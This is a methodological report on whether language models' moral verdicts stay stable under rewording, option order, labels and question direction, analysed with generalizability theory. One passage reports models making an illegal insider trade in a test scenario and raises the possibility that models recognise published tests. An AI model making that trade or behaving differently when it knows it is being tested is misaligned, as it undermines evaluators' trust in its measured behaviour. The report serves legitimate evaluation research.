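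Ten pairs are too few to support much of a conclusion. Madur puts the uncertainty at about 20 percentage points either way, and even agreement on all ten pairs is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. Taking the majority of three answers as each verdict also hides moderate effects. If a model gave a verdict 95% of the time under one wording and 75% of the time under the other, the two majorities would still match 84% of the time. Madur wrote the pairs alone, and many scenarios in the full set of 100 are textbook cases, such as the trolley problem, that almost certainly appear in the models' training data.

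Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, provide better evidence of stability. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to continue intensive care for a very premature baby. A model split each case into neutral text and the phrases that carried the moral considerations. It then paraphrased one phrase at a time, changing between 20% and 100% of its words and leaving the rest of the case unchanged. They ran every version ten times at temperature 1.

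Chandak and colleagues took the majority verdict on the original text and counted how often other answers differed from it. When the original text was repeated, 3% of answers differed. For paraphrases, the average was below 9% at every degree of rewording, and a statistical test found no difference from the repeats. As a check, they reversed the moral content, for example by describing a patient who wanted one treatment as wanting the other. Answers then differed much more often, so the models were not simply ignoring the changed phrases.

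These results rule out large effects on most dilemmas, but not on a few. If rewording completely reversed the verdicts on 5% of dilemmas and left the rest unchanged, the average departure rate would rise by only about 5 percentage points. Chandak and colleagues used a rank-based test, which could easily miss a change confined to so few dilemmas. The rewordings also left most of each text unchanged, whereas Libert and colleagues rewrote their texts from beginning to end.

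The amount of rewriting seems to matter. In a supplementary experiment, Libert and colleagues changed one feature at a time in an older test where a model managing investments can trade on inside information, and ran each version 300 times. Among the four models that ever made the illegal trade, changing the manager's name or the software tools' names had weak to moderate effects, while changing the wording and sentence structure had a strong one. Llama 3.3 made the trade 0% of the time under some company names and 88.7% under another variant. Three other models never made it in 27,000 trials. They may reliably avoid insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise a published test.

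### Can answer scoring create the effect?

The practice of evaluating models on many prompts comes from tests of ability. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) objected that the leading benchmarks gave each task a single instruction. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo generate paraphrases, removed the faulty ones by hand and kept roughly 200 instructions per task. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Scherrer and colleagues had varied the form of moral questions a year earlier, but on a much smaller scale.

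Small edits had large and inconsistent effects. In a task that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger version by 46. For 15 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found two valid instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. They recommended reporting average performance over many instructions to measure robustness, and the best result for developers who need only one instruction that works.

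For some of the tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rigid scoring causes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. Rewording an instruction can change how a model phrases its answer without changing the answer itself, and exact matching then marks a correct reply as wrong.

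Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. In the alternative, a second model judged whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Google's Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with the conventional method and 0.005 with the judge. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates was 0.30 with the conventional method and 0.92 with the judge. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rule already accepted equivalent expressions.

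Scoring can make a model's moral verdicts appear to change with the wording when they don't. Suppose a model recommends reporting the colleague in 60 of 100 answers under each of two wordings, and silence in the other 40. Under the first wording, all 60 answers for reporting say "report it". Under the second, 30 of the 60 say "Dana should go to the head teacher", and a rule that searches for "report" discards them. The measured share for reporting is then 60% under the first wording and 43% (30 of 70) under the second, although the model recommended reporting equally often under both.

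In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study in which the small model Llama 2 7B chose whom a self-driving car should spare. They used text patterns to extract the choices. About 20% of the 50,000 answers matched neither option and were excluded from the analysis. Many of the excluded answers were refusals to choose, and their number changed with the format of the prompt. Part of the apparent change in the model's preferences could therefore reflect a change in which answers were kept. Some formats also reversed the choices among the valid answers, so exclusion cannot explain the whole change.

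Hua and colleagues' own data contain evidence that wording still matters when the scoring is sound. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, some templates led to correct answers and others to incorrect ones. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay almost constant across templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A stable average may be good enough for comparing models' overall ability, but it can hide a reversal in what a model recommends to Dana.

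A judge model is also a less certain remedy for moral questions, because Hua and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer and a moral dilemma does not come with one. Judges are sensitive to wording too. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items that puts each question to a judge in two wordings, notes that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its decision on individual items. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 judge prompts and found that none of six features, including length and the role assigned to the judge, predicted how well models agreed when using the prompt. Choosing a judge prompt by such features is therefore unlikely to work. The judge should receive the same prompt for all wordings of a dilemma, and people should check a sample of its decisions under each wording, because an error rate that differs between wordings would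 look the same as a wording effect.

The scoring objection probably does not explain the gaps that Libert and colleagues found. They chose dilemmas in which a text pattern could detect a specific action, such as entering the code that stops the leak, so the model had much less freedom to express its decision in different ways. A pattern can still miss an action that takes an unexpected form. Reading a few dozen transcripts from two wordings 99 points apart would settle whether scoring explains the gap.

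### Which wordings belong in the set

Between-wording variance depends on which wordings are tested. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, for instance, changing the narrator flipped far more verdicts than surface edits did, so the size of the wording effect depended on which edits counted as wording.

Near-identical wordings underestimate the variance. Five versions of Dana's dilemma that differ by a comma and a synonym will probably produce almost the same verdict rate, which won't show how the model responds when another person describes the case. Paraphrases written by a language model may have this weakness even when they look varied. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 for typos and other changes to individual words. They suggest one possible reason is that a model's paraphrases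 standardise the language and so make the questions easier. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, produced more natural variation by translating prompts through a series of very different languages and back into English. Asking several people to describe the case in their own words would come even closer to the range of wordings a deployed model receives.

If rewording a prompt also changes its meaning, the estimate of wording variance will be too large. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes two prompts that look similar but differ in meaning. In both, a cat and a porcelain cup are falling and there is time to deal with only one of them. In the first, the cat has jumped from a table towards a thick carpet and the cup is heading for a tiled floor. In the second, the cat is falling from a high balcony onto stone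 and the cup towards a padded box. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of answers across the full set of scenes of the first type, and in every answer across the ten scenes of the second type. Li and colleagues changed the facts to check that models respond to danger. Anyone who treated the two prompts as paraphrases would record a sensible response as instability.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, which requires the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Romanou and colleagues used a further check for factual questions, accepting a rewording if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed nothing needed to find it. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer to compare, so people have to judge whether two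 versions describe the same case.

Checking the paraphrases matters most when the set is small. Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% of the generated paraphrases for one benchmark and about 16% for another. Including the faulty ones barely changed their model rankings, but they averaged over a couple of hundred instructions per task. If 10% of paraphrases are faulty, a set of five has a 41% chance of containing at least one, and a single outlier can account for most of the variance in a set that small.

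Suppose a reviewer notices that the fifth wording of Dana's dilemma, which has a rate of 0.3, says that Dana "suspects" the colleague instead of having found out. Being unsure gives Dana a good reason to hold back. Removing this wording raises the mean rate from 0.64 to 0.73 and lowers the between-wording standard deviation from 0.24 to 0.17, which halves the variance.

The reviewer has to decide whether to keep a wording without knowing the verdict rates. A reviewer who knows them may be tempted to find flaws in the wordings that changed the verdict, and removing those wordings will make any model look stable. To prevent this, Li and colleagues had five reviewers assess every candidate scene without seeing the models' answers, and fixed the selection before testing began. Where reviewers disagree about a wording, researchers can publish it and report the standard deviation with and without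 it.

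## Variation when options, labels or the direction of the question change

No study can test every wording of a dilemma, so the wordings it uses are a sample, and a different sample would give somewhat different results. But a question with two options has only two option orders, so a study can use both, and an average over them contains no error from the choice of orders.

### Fixed and random facets

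A facet is a condition of measurement, such as wording or option order, that could acceptably have been different. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a facet is random when its levels are a sample from a larger set that the researcher wants to generalise to. It is fixed when the study includes every possible level, or when the researcher does not need to generalise beyond the levels used. Two options have only two orders, so a study can include both and treat order as fixed. Six options can appear in 720 orders, so a researcher would usually draw some at random and treat order as a random facet.

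Analysts can treat answer labels such as "A" and "B" or "Case 1" and "Case 2" as a sample of possible labels or as fixed, meaning the only labels of interest. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* describes the same choice for the questions in a school survey that reuses four questions every four years. A researcher who always labels the options "A" and "B" can treat the labels as fixed, but the results then apply only to questions with those labels.

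In an invented example, Priya has promised to help a friend move house, but a shelter urgently needs someone to cover a shift that day. A model endorses keeping the promise in 85% of answers when that option comes first and in 45% when it comes second, an average of 65% across the two orders.

The size of the order effect is easier to compare with the model's preference on a scale from −1 (always against keeping the promise) to 1 (always in favour). A verdict rate *p* becomes 2*p* − 1 on this scale, so the two rates become 0.70 and −0.10. Then

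stance = (0.70 + (−0.10))/2 = 0.30

order pull = (0.70 − (−0.10))/2 = 0.40.

The majority verdict changes with the order because the order pull is larger than the stance. This happens whenever the pull is larger, and only then.

A researcher who uses only one order will report a rate near 0.85 or 0.45, each 0.20 away from the average of 0.65. Even with 10,000 repeats in the first order, the estimate is 0.20 too high. Sending 50 repeats in each order gives 0.65 on average, with a standard error of 0.043. Choosing the order at random for each of the 100 calls also gives 0.65 on average, but with a slightly larger standard error of 0.048 because the split will rarely be exactly even.

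The average, 0.65, is free of the mean effect of order, but no answer to Priya's dilemma shows that the model "really" favours the promise 65% of the time. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used a similar average. It ran a moral questionnaire with a six-point scale twice, once with 1 as the lowest rating and once with 1 as the highest, and took the midpoint of the two results as the model's score. The midpoint does not depend on the direction of the scale, but the paper does not claim that it is closer to the truth than either result.

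### When the order effect depends on the wording

To save calls, a researcher may send half of the wordings with the options in one order and the other half with the order reversed. The average effect of order then cancels. But the effect of order may also differ between wordings, and this design neither removes nor reveals that interaction.

In Sam's dilemma about the false expenses claim, putting "tell the manager" first raised the verdict rate by 0.14 under both wordings. Suppose the rates were these instead:

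| | "Tell the manager" printed first | "Say nothing" printed first |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Wording 2 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The overall average is still 0.62, and the averages for each wording and each order are the same as before. A researcher who sends wording 1 with "tell the manager" first and wording 2 with "say nothing" first gets an average of (0.90 + 0.54)/2 = 0.72. The opposite assignment gives (0.56 + 0.48)/2 = 0.52. Both designs are balanced, but each misses the overall average by 0.10. With the original rates, either assignment would have given 0.62.

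Sending all four prompts gives the correct average for these two wordings. It also shows that the order effect is 0.34 under wording 1 and −0.06 under wording 2, so the average effect of 0.14 describes neither. The effect under a third wording remains unknown. With many wordings and orders assigned at random, errors of this kind tend to average out, but they make the estimate less precise.

The effect of order can depend heavily on the scenario. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave models scenarios from an earlier psychology experiment, which involved three professions and counterbalanced whether the man or the woman came first. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average effect of order explained 12% of the variance left after accounting for the other effects, and the interaction between order and profession explained 28%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 27% and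 38%. Both were 0.2% for the human participants in the original experiment. An average order effect would therefore misdescribe these models' responses to at least some of the professions.

Reversing the order of the options can also change how a model ranks moral wrongs. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, which of two acts was worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm. The study compared every pair of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders. It read the probabilities of the two answers instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise did not cause the differences between the orders.

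Each model had six sets of comparisons, one per level of severity, 30 in total. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or which choices formed a cycle (A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A). This is a strict test, because a single pair crossing 50% can change a ranking of seven principles. But some changes were much larger. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other.

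When the study averaged over orders and severity levels, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, this ranking matched none of the 12 sets of choices that went into it. Averaging over severity may have contributed to this mismatch as much as averaging over order. Still, the average does not show how much the choices changed between orders, so a study that counterbalances order should also publish the results for each order.

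### Labels and unbalanced options in self-driving car dilemmas

An order effect can look like a moral preference if one kind of option comes first more often than the other. Oh and Demberg found this problem in the study they repeated, *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) by Takemoto. Its scenarios describe a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and "Case 1" and "Case 2" give two outcomes with different victims. The software that generated the scenarios did not balance the cases, so the option associated with the larger group was Case 1 about 75% of the time. Characteristics such as age, sex and social status were similarly unbalanced, and whether an option favoured passengers or pedestrians depended entirely on its case number.

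A model that ignored the story and always answered "Case 1" would thus appear to favour the larger group in 75% of scenarios, and one that always answered "Case 2" would appear to favour the smaller group just as often. When Oh and Demberg replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

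Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each characteristic was equally likely to appear in either case. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% of these scenarios, and its measured preferences on most characteristics were close to zero. The counterbalancing kept the model's label habit from looking like a preference for people over pets or for the young over the old. But a model that weighed the victims carefully and was evenly split would also show preferences close to zero, so researchers also need to report how often the model chose each label.

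They then changed the labels and the order separately and counted how often the model's choice changed between the two outcomes.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels, leave the texts in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Swap the texts, leave the labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Use "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |

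Mistral's results show why both swaps are useful. Swapping the texts reversed 78% of its choices, which means it usually picked the same position regardless of the text there. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but swapping only the labels changed just 10% of choices, so a preference for one position fits the figures better.

Some of the changes in the table are sampling noise, because the models ran at temperature 0.6. The study did not report how often identical prompts disagreed, but the results for Llama 3.1 70B limit how large this noise can be. Replacing the separator between the instructions and the cases with two vertical bars changed 11% of the model's choices. Different prompts disagree at least as often as repeats do on average, so noise can account for at most about 11 of the 19 percentage points of change when the texts were swapped.

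Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats in 13% of scenarios, and Llama 2 7B did so in none. The models handled easier questions well, such as whether to spare a group of people or kill them, so failure to follow the instructions probably does not explain the changes. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally in dilemmas. Their evidence is strong for Llama 2 but weaker for Llama 3.1 70B, which was fairly consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets.

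All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and several are very small by current standards. The study shows how unbalanced options can create a false preference, but its percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Separating position from the word "yes"

A yes/no question can be asked in either direction, so a model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" should answer "no" to "do you oppose?". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, reported a yes-no bias that makes models' advice inconsistent. Cheung told 404 Media that the result was surprising because people do not show this bias. The paper suggests that companies may introduce or amplify it when they train models to behave like good chatbots.

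The bias could have several causes, because in a question that ends "answer yes or no", "yes" is a particular word, the option printed first, and the answer that affirms what the question asks. Huang designed a 2026 study to separate these causes, using 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Most are based on historical events, and in each one, weighing harms and benefits favours one action while a moral rule favours another. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting. The main dataset contains 1.35 million trials.

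The basic design has four prompts, which combine two questions (whether the model approves of the action, or whether it opposes it) with two answer orders ("yes or no" and "no or yes"). The table shows how three simple kinds of respondent would answer.

| Question | Printed answers | Favours the action | Always says "no" | Always picks the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | yes | no | no |
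| Do you approve? | no or yes | yes | no | yes |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | no | no | no |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | no | no | yes |

In the usual order, "yes or no", the last two respondents give identical answers. They can be told apart only when "no" comes first.

Huang measures the inconsistency as how often the model endorses the action when asked whether it approves, minus how often it endorses the action when asked whether it opposes. This report calls the difference the apparent contrast. A "no" to the second question counts as an endorsement. A consistent model scores 0 however often it endorses the action. A model that always says "no" never endorses the action under "approve" and always endorses it under "oppose", so its contrast is 0 − 1 = −1. A model that always says "yes" scores 1.

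With "yes or no", a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for the first answer both raise the contrast. With "no or yes", they work against each other:

contrast with "yes or no" = word + position

contrast with "no or yes" = word − position.

The word pull is therefore half the sum of the two contrasts, and the position pull is half their difference. A negative word pull is a bias towards "no", and a negative position pull is a bias towards the second answer.

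Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had an apparent contrast of −0.91 in the usual order. Huang divides this into a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21, which implies a contrast of about −0.48 when "no" comes first. Across both directions of the question, the model therefore answered "no" about 95% of the time when "no" came second and 74% of the time when it came first. Reversing the printed answers reduces the bias, but most of it remains.

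### Separating the word from the verdict

In the equations, the "word pull" still combines any preference a model has for the word "no" with any tendency to reject whatever a question proposes. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no".

The eight prompts cover every combination of three choices: whether the question asks about approving or opposing the action, whether "yes" is assigned to A or B, and whether the "yes" option comes first or second. A preference for the letter A makes affirmative answers more likely in four prompts and less likely in the other four, so it cancels across the eight. A preference for the first option cancels in the same way, as does a view for or against the action. Huang calls any remaining tendency to affirm "verdict attachment". It equals the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones, so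 0 means an even split.

For GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off, verdict attachment was +0.42, so 71% of its answers were affirmative. Huang's figures imply that Luna affirmed 57% of the questions about approving an action and 85% of those about opposing it. A researcher who labelled the options with letters and asked only whether Luna approved would conclude that it endorsed the actions 57% of the time. Another who asked only whether Luna opposed them would conclude 15%. Their estimates would differ by 42 points even if both counterbalanced the letters and the option order perfectly.

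The result did not depend on the letters. Luna's verdict attachment was +0.38 with the labels "1" and "2" and +0.39 with plus and minus signs. It was positive for all five pairs of labels at all three levels of reasoning.

| Configuration | Apparent contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
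| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high reasoning | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

A balanced audit looks for an excess of one answer across "approve" and "oppose" versions of a question, with the options printed in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 fails because it still strongly favours the word "no" when the direction and order change. Luna passes because its answers are split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". The audit always uses these words, so it can't show what Luna does when a letter stands for "yes". When letters replace the words, Sonnet no longer tends to reject the proposal, but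 Luna now tends to affirm it.

Huang says Luna's near-zero contrast conceals its verdict attachment. For this to be true of ordinary yes/no questions, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" would have to offset Luna's tendency to affirm. Alternatively, the letter code itself may make Luna affirm more often, in which case the yes/no answers conceal nothing. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna favoured "I do", whichever verdict it stood for. This counts against the first explanation, because it suggests that Luna does not avoid affirmative words in general. Under either explanation, a result from yes/no questions does not carry over to the same questions answered with letters.

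### How the direction is reversed also matters

Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations, this time reversing the question by asking about the opposite course of action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". In Sam's case, for instance, one question would be whether to tell the manager and the other whether to say nothing.

Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers, and from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs. The confidence intervals for all three new values included zero. Luna's word pull in ordinary yes/no questions went from −0.03 to −0.29, a clear preference for "no". The balanced audit that passed Luna under the first method would therefore probably have flagged it under the second. Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85.

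These changes are interactions between the answer format and the wording of the question, so Huang limits the claim about Luna's +0.42 to questions that swap "approve" and "oppose". Testing whether a model tends to affirm moral proposals in general would require reversing the question in several ways and treating those reversals as a sample, as with other wordings. Asking the model for a decision in its own words avoids the answer code.

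### How far the figures can be trusted

The figures for Sonnet 4.5 without thinking are less reliable than one would expect from the number of trials. Separating the effect of word from that of position requires a usable answer to all four prompts in a set, and only 43% of the planned sets were complete. The letter experiment had complete sets for only 11 dilemmas. If the model failed to give a plain "yes" or "no" more often on certain dilemmas, the estimates may not represent the full collection. The word pull is so large that its direction is hardly in doubt, but the second decimal place of the estimate is unreliable. Luna's sets were all complete.

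Across the study, 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one detectable effect after a correction for the number of comparisons. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

Reasoning often reduced the effects, but not evenly. With thinking turned on, Sonnet 4.5's apparent contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's apparent contrast hardly changed between no reasoning and high reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell by almost half, an improvement that the contrast alone would not have shown. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position pull (−0.13 to −0.02) but barely changed the word pull (−0.15 to −0.16). Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, so a change in the hosted system may have contributed.

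A small average effect can also come from easy dilemmas. If a model is almost certain about an action, changing the order or the answer word will rarely change its verdict, even if the same change would have a large effect on a closer case. Judging by its numerical ratings, Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly divided on only three of the dilemmas, and Huang attributes its small apparent contrast to two large pulls in opposite directions that the dilemmas mostly hide. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to evenly divided on 17 of 18, and its word and position pulls were both about 0.01. This near-zero result is much better evidence of stability than Gemini's small contrast, because GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts could have changed more easily on these dilemmas.

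## Generalizability theory applied to moral verdicts

Repeats, wordings and option orders can each change a verdict, and the effect of one often depends on the others. Generalizability theory puts all these effects into a single equation and estimates how much variance each contributes. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set it out at length in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the usual source for the formulas. Psychologists developed the theory for tests in which people answer several questions and several raters score the answers. In a moral survey, models replace the people and dilemmas replace the questions.

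### The linear model

Suppose a researcher gives several models a set of dilemmas about honesty. The designated option in each dilemma is the honest one, such as telling the manager. Every model gets every dilemma in every wording and both option orders, so the design is fully crossed. Each combination of model, dilemma, wording and order is a cell. Repeats are nested in the cells because the third repeat of one prompt is unrelated to the third repeat of another.

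The theory writes each score as the overall average plus a series of effects:

score = average + M + D + W + O + MD + MW + MO + DW + DO + WO + MDW + MDO + MWO + DWO + MDWO + E

M, D, W and O stand for model, dilemma, wording and order. Two or more letters together stand for an interaction, and E stands for the difference between repeats. Each effect has a mean of zero and its own variance, called its variance component.

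| Term | What a large variance component means |
|---|---|
| M | Some models choose the honest option more often than others |
| D | Some dilemmas draw more honest verdicts than others from the models in general |
| W | Some wordings draw more honest verdicts across all models and dilemmas |
| O | Printing the honest option first changes its rate across the board |
| MD | Models differ in which dilemmas get the honest verdict |
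| MW | A wording raises the honest rate for some models and lowers it for others |
| MO | Some models favour the first option more than others do |
| DW | A wording changes the verdict on some dilemmas only, in the same way for all models |
| DO | Order matters more on some dilemmas than on others |
| WO | Order matters more under some wordings than under others |
| MDW | A wording changes one model's verdict on one dilemma |
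| MDO | Order changes one model's verdict on one dilemma |
| MWO | A wording strengthens the order effect for some models and weakens it for others |
| DWO | A wording strengthens the order effect on some dilemmas and weakens it on others |
| MDWO | One exact prompt has an effect on one model that no simpler pattern explains |
| E | The same model answers the same prompt differently |

A cell's true verdict rate, *p*, is the sum of the overall average and every term except E. E is sampling noise, and its variance component is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the cells.

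M is interpretable only if the designated options share a property. Huang always designated the action that weighing costs and benefits would favour, so a model's average over the dilemmas shows how often it chooses that action. If a researcher picked the designated option by coin toss, the average would carry no information about the model.

Whether W can be estimated separately also depends on the design. "What should Sam do?" and "Which is the right choice for Sam?" can end any story once the name is changed, so a researcher can cross these wordings with the dilemmas. Libert and colleagues instead rewrote each story in full, so the first version of their chemical leak dilemma doesn't correspond to any version of another dilemma. Their wordings are nested in dilemmas, which means W can't be separated from DW, or MW from MDW.

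If every prompt is run equally often in both orders, every term containing O cancels out of the averages, leaving M, D, W, MD, MW, DW, MDW and E.

### Relative and absolute error

A model's universe score is its average over all the dilemmas and wordings that the researcher would accept. A study uses only *d* dilemmas, *w* wordings and *n* repeats, so the observed average differs from the universe score by some error. How much of that error matters depends on how the researcher will use the scores.

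Some studies only rank the models. If every model answers the same dilemmas in the same wordings, a wording that makes all of them more honest by 10 points leaves the ranking alone. Only the terms that affect models differently count:

relative error variance = MD/*d* + MW/*w* + MDW/(*dw*) + E/(*dwn*)

Other studies compare a model with a fixed standard, for example whether it recommends honesty at least 80% of the time. A wording that adds 10 points for every model could then carry a model over the line, so the shared effects count too:

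absolute error variance = relative error variance + D/*d* + W/*w* + DW/(*dw*)

The generalizability coefficient is M/(M + relative error variance), and the dependability coefficient is M/(M + absolute error variance). Both range from 0, when the observed differences are all error, to 1, when there is no error.

### One hundred answers arranged in two ways

In an invented example, the variance components are 0.010 for M, 0.030 for MD, 0.006 for MW, 0.040 for MDW and 0.150 for E. The models' universe scores therefore have a standard deviation of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Each model answers each of 20 dilemmas five times, giving 100 answers. The honest option is printed first for half of these answers, and order has the same effect on all of a model's prompts, so the effect cancels.

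The researcher can use five wordings once each or one wording five times.

| Source of error | Five wordings, once each | One wording, five times |
|---|---|---|
| MD: 0.030 over 20 dilemmas | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| MW: 0.006 over 5 wordings or 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0060 |
| MDW: 0.040 over 100 pairs or 20 | 0.0004 | 0.0020 |
| E: 0.150 over 100 answers | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Relative error variance | 0.0046 | 0.0110 |
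| Generalizability coefficient | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Both designs collect the same number of answers and have the same amount of sampling noise. The second design does worse because its single wording favours some models over others, and repeating the question in the same words does not reduce that effect. If the scores are roughly normal, a study with a coefficient of 0.68 ranks two randomly chosen models correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 74% for a coefficient of 0.48.

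The dependability coefficient also includes D, W and DW. The other five components add up to 0.236, and the variance of a yes/no score can't exceed 0.25, which leaves at most 0.014 for these three. With 0.006 for D, 0.002 for W and 0.003 for DW, the coefficient is 0.65 for five wordings and 0.43 for one.

All these figures treat the 20 dilemmas as a sample from a larger set. Brennan's rules allow a researcher who cares only about these 20 to treat them as fixed. The variance from models responding differently to particular dilemmas (0.0015) then counts as signal instead of error, which raises the coefficients to 0.79 and 0.55. However, the results no longer generalize to other dilemmas about honesty.

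Writing separate wordings for each dilemma would also change the result. The effects in MW and MDW would then vary from dilemma to dilemma and average out over 100 different texts in the first design and 20 in the second, giving coefficients of 0.74 and 0.65. Using a single template for a whole survey is riskier than using a single version of each story, because any advantage the template gives a model applies to every dilemma.

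Repeated runs can agree closely even when the grades depend on the wording of the scoring guide and the choice of model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated three language models that graded 120 written requests with four versions of a scoring guide. When one model graded the requests five times with one version, the runs agreed almost perfectly (median 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement). But the generalizability coefficient of a single grade was only 0.74 when the grade had to generalize to other versions of the guide and other models. The peculiarities of one guide and one model recur in every run, so an agreement statistic cannot separate them from real differences between the requests.

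### What the scores are meant to tell apart

The example so far compares how often models favour honesty, so the models are the object of measurement. The same answers can be used to study other questions, and a variance term that is error for one question may be the signal for another.

If a researcher wants to know on which dilemmas a model differs from the others, the signal is MD, the differences between the models' profiles. M and MW drop out because they raise or lower a model's whole profile, and the error is (MDW + E/*n*)/*w*. D is the signal if the question is which dilemmas get honest verdicts from models in general, and MD is then a source of error. The table assumes ten models for this question.

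| Object of measurement | Signal | Five wordings, once each | One wording, five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | M = 0.010 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Profiles across dilemmas | MD = 0.030 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Dilemmas | D = 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The signal for profiles is three times as large as the signal for models, but the coefficient is lower because a model's result on one dilemma is based on only five answers, while its overall average is based on 100. A survey can therefore rank models adequately but measure unreliably what any of them recommends in Sam's case.

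Huang made dilemmas the object of measurement and calculated the coefficient separately for each of the 23 configurations. The scores were the models' numerical ratings, and the facet was the form of the rating question. The coefficient, which measures how well one randomly chosen form preserves the order of the dilemmas, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the variation between forms, the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" contributed 44.6%, the direction of the scale 19.9%, and the interaction of the two 25.3%. Whether the scale ran to 10 or to 100 contributed 2% to 3%.

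These coefficients are high partly because the dilemmas differ so much. In every configuration, their scores covered at least two thirds of the scale from −1 to 1. The typical standard deviation between forms was 0.139. Ignoring sampling noise, that gives a coefficient of 0.93 for dilemmas whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0.67 for dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.2, even though the variation between forms is the same. A coefficient depends on both the forms and the dilemmas, so these values will not apply to a survey made up entirely of close calls.

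A high coefficient does not show that the scores measure a moral preference. Kishore gave all the simulated models a bias towards longer requests. The bias raised the coefficient because it looked like a real difference between requests, and only a comparison with human graders revealed it. In a moral survey, a habit that one model shows under every wording would be counted in M. If all the questions asked whether a model approves of an action and used letters for the answers, GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm would count as a moral difference from other models.

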